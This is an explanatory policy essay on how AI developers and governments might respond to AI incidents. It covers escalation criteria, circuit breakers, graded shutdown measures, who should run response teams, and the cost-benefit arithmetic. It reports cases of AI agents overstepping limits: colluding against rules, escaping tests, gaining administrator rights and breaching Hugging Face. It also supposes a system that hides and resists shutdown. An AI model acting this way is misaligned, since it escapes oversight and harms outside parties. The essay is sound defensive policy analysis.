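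In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. They classified five cases as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The loss-of-control case reached only "alert", and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin was classified as "discard". These results are not necessarily mistakes, because an incident can be an emergency for a developer without needing an international response. The researchers chose the cases and applied the criteria themselves, so the test can reveal weak points in the criteria but not how often they would fail in practice.

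Their most useful proposal is to escalate some events before anyone has confirmed harm. These events are a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of a model's weights from the developer's control, and the developer's loss of control over a model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. The World Health Organization applies the same principle to smallpox by requiring countries to report any case. By contrast, according to Gomez and colleagues, California's SB 53 counts the removal of weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

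Standing response staff would also assess incidents with the same cause together. At OpenAI, the message board in May, the alarm in June and the failed service in July might each have seemed manageable. All three involved agents working together against the rules, so staff who had reviewed them as a group would have had a stronger reason to delay the restart.

A developer's own team can act on things it can observe, such as an agent obtaining administrator rights or reaching the internet from a closed test, without deciding whether they amount to loss of control. This makes the lack of an agreed definition of loss of control less of a problem for the team.

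The harder problem is the cost of false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that monitors watch 10,000 runs a day and wrongly flag one in 1,000. Staff would pause ten harmless runs a day, and if each pause cost $20,000, the total would be $73 million a year. A developer can reduce this cost by matching the response to the seriousness of the warning sign. It might cut one agent's internet access after a suspicious message, and stop the whole run only if agents gain administrator rights.

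### Accidents too fast or out of reach

Some AI accidents might happen too quickly for people to intervene. Gruetzemacher gives the example of many agents competing for a resource, such as energy or liquidity in financial markets, and exhausting it. He proposes circuit breakers, automatic stops installed in advance and designed to be reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. After a stop, people would check what had happened, revoke credentials and decide whether to restart.

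This is a good answer to accidents that end once the systems are disconnected from each other. It also depends on detection, which was unreliable when Anthropic tested its own monitor.

An AI system that deliberately resists control could adapt to a circuit breaker. For this case, Gruetzemacher proposes a planned series of increasingly strong measures, each requiring authorisation. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. Stronger ones cut off networks and computing, and the most extreme shut down power supplies, despite the catastrophic harm this would do. A developer's team could carry out the mild measures, but only governments could legitimately order the extreme ones.

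If regaining control is impossible, no response plan can help. Gruetzemacher would spend money on preventing such a situation, for example by giving people physical switches to shut down energy infrastructure. Nuclear engineers take the same approach to the sudden failure of a reactor pressure vessel.

Response capacity is also limited because a developer cannot recall model weights once they are released or stolen. It can still warn likely victims, describe how to recognise an attack and help them investigate. This could reduce the damage, but it would not stop the model from running. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls for strong protection for weights before anyone develops sufficiently capable systems.

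A developer might be able to stop only part of the misuse when an attacker uses several AI tools. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, the security company CrowdStrike said a hacker in a recent attack had used several AI tools, some of them developed in China, to steal data on tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. He also reportedly asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell the data. Anthropic can close an account on its own service, but if the hacker ran any of the other models on his own computer, that model's developer could not have cut off his access.

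### Prevention and complacency

A developer might save more by preventing accidents than by preparing to respond to them. The breach of Hugging Face supports this view, because the agents could not have attacked another company if OpenAI had kept them off the internet. Mengesha accepts that prevention comes first for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival.

He replies that a developer's next dollar may still do more good if spent on response, because so much existing effort goes into prevention. Even very good safeguards eventually fail if they are tested often enough. If safeguards stop 99% of serious failures and 100 would otherwise occur in a year, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The argument is strongest for the cheap parts of a response capacity, such as clear authority and a list of where every model is running, and weaker for a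 large dedicated team, which could take skilled security staff away from prevention.

People might also accept more risk if they can see that a response capacity exists. President Trump has said of AI systems that we "always have something to stop them", as Axios reported in September 2026. NDTV reports that experts doubt whether shutting down every AI system would be practical. Politicians or executives who wrongly believe that AI systems can always be stopped may approve models they would otherwise delay.

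If a response succeeds three times in ten and then prevents half the loss, an 18% rise in the number of accidents would cancel its benefit. Regulators can limit developers' temptation to take more risks by applying the nuclear rule that accident management must not excuse a weak design. Developers would then have to show that a model was safe enough without counting on their response team.

### Which incidents meet the three conditions

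The table applies the three conditions for useful standing capacity to the main types of AI incident.

| Incident | Slow enough? | Known action? | Improvisation too slow? | Value of a standing team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape a test but still run on the developer's computers | Often, hours to days | Yes, stop them and revoke credentials | Yes, judging by July 2026 | High |
| A customer misuses a model on the developer's service | Often | Yes, close the account and warn victims | Usually not, as this can be daily work | Moderate, mainly at night or in a large attack |
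| An agent or thief copies weights to outside machines | Perhaps, until the copying is complete | Yes at first, then only with a cloud provider's help | Probably | High during the copying, low afterwards |
| Somebody misuses a downloaded model | Varies | Not for the developer | Does not apply | Low, limited to helping victims |
| Automated systems disrupt each other within seconds | No | Yes, an automatic stop | Yes | Low until the stop has worked |
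| A highly capable system hides and resists shutdown | Unknown | Only in part | Probably | Uncertain |

The case for a standing team is therefore strong when agents are still running on the developer's own computers. Stopping the runs in time would have prevented the breach of Hugging Face. A team is much less useful once a model is running somewhere else. Its value is hardest to judge in the accident that worries many researchers most, in which a system plans against its developers. Preparing for ordinary escapes might help early in such an accident, but success against careless agents is weak evidence that a team could stop a determined one.

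### Who should run it

A developer could keep its own team, share one with its rivals or rely on a government team.

| | In-house team | Shared consortium | Government team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes, with authority to act | Hours or days, unless members grant access beforehand | Hours or days, unless officials already work on site |
| Access | Full | Whatever the member allows | Whatever the law or the developer allows |
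| Independence | Weak | Moderate, as members pay for it | Strong, if it has its own experts |
| Trust between rivals | Needed only for sharing warnings | Needed for almost everything | Less needed, but rivals must trust the government with secrets |

Only an in-house team is likely to be fast enough to stop a run. But its members have to interrupt their colleagues' work, possibly just before an important deadline. A company can protect the team by making a pause the default and by promising not to punish anyone for a false alarm.

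The oil companies' approach transfers only partly to AI. A capping stack can fit many wells with the right adapter, but each AI developer has its own computer systems, and an outsider would need time to learn them. Developers would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers into systems that hold their most valuable secrets. A consortium would be more useful for work that needs less access, such as keeping a shared list of contacts, running exercises and lending investigators to victims. It could offer a small company like Hugging Face a tested AI model and the computing power to run it.

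Wasil and colleagues propose a US government unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency. It would be supported by a hotline staffed by specialists, regular drills and auditors stationed inside AI companies, like the inspectors who work permanently at US nuclear plants. Auditors who already knew a company's systems could remove much of the delay in getting government help.

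*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes requiring developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would coordinate emergency containment if necessary, investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to fix the same weakness. A developer's in-house team can't require other companies to make fixes. But Ortega's proposal covers models already released to the public, so it might have missed agents in an internal test, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

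Developers may hesitate to call an agency that can also punish them. Aviation investigators reduce this problem by studying near misses without assigning blame, and AI regulators could do the same for companies that report promptly.

Some governments have begun to practise the decisions they would have to make in a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members in a simulated crisis. Such exercises can prepare ministers to make decisions, but not to stop a model themselves.

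The best arrangement is probably a combination in which each developer keeps its own team to stop its models, a government body tests those teams and coordinates help for the public, and a small consortium supports victims and runs joint exercises.

### What would justify $50 million a year

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer spends $50 million a year on its capacity, that R is 0.3 and that a successful response averts a loss of $10 billion. The break-even chance is then

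p* = $50 million / (0.3 × $10 billion) ≈ 0.017,

or about 1.7% a year. The capacity would pay for itself if the developer had an accident of this kind more than about once in 60 years. An R of 0.3 means that each of the five steps in the response succeeds slightly less than four times in five.

| Assumption changed | Break-even chance per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 60 years |
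| R = 0.1 | 5% | 20 years |
| Cost of $10 million | 0.33% | 300 years |
| False alarms add $73 million to the cost | 4.1% | 24 years |
| Averted loss of $1 billion | 17% | 6 years |
| Averted loss of $100 billion | 0.17% | 600 years |

Nobody has enough data to say whether the real chance is above 1.7%. The breaches of 2026 show that agents can escape from tests, but no published account suggests a loss near $10 billion. Breaches that cause smaller losses can still justify a smaller team. With R still at 0.3, a team that cost $10 million a year and averted $50 million each time it succeeded would break even at two such breaches every three years.

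Using the same figures, suppose five developers share one $50 million capacity through a consortium instead of keeping in-house teams, but R falls to 0.1 because outsiders take longer to get access. The consortium breaks even if each developer has a 1% chance of an accident a year. Five separate teams cost $250 million but avert three times as much loss, so they are the better choice once each developer's annual chance exceeds 2%.

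If a developer would bear only $1 billion of the $10 billion loss, its own break-even chance is 17%, and it may reasonably refuse to pay for a team that would be worthwhile for society. This is the strongest argument for legally requiring the capacity. A regulator could start with the cheapest part by requiring each developer to shut down a whole model family in front of an independent observer and report how long it took.
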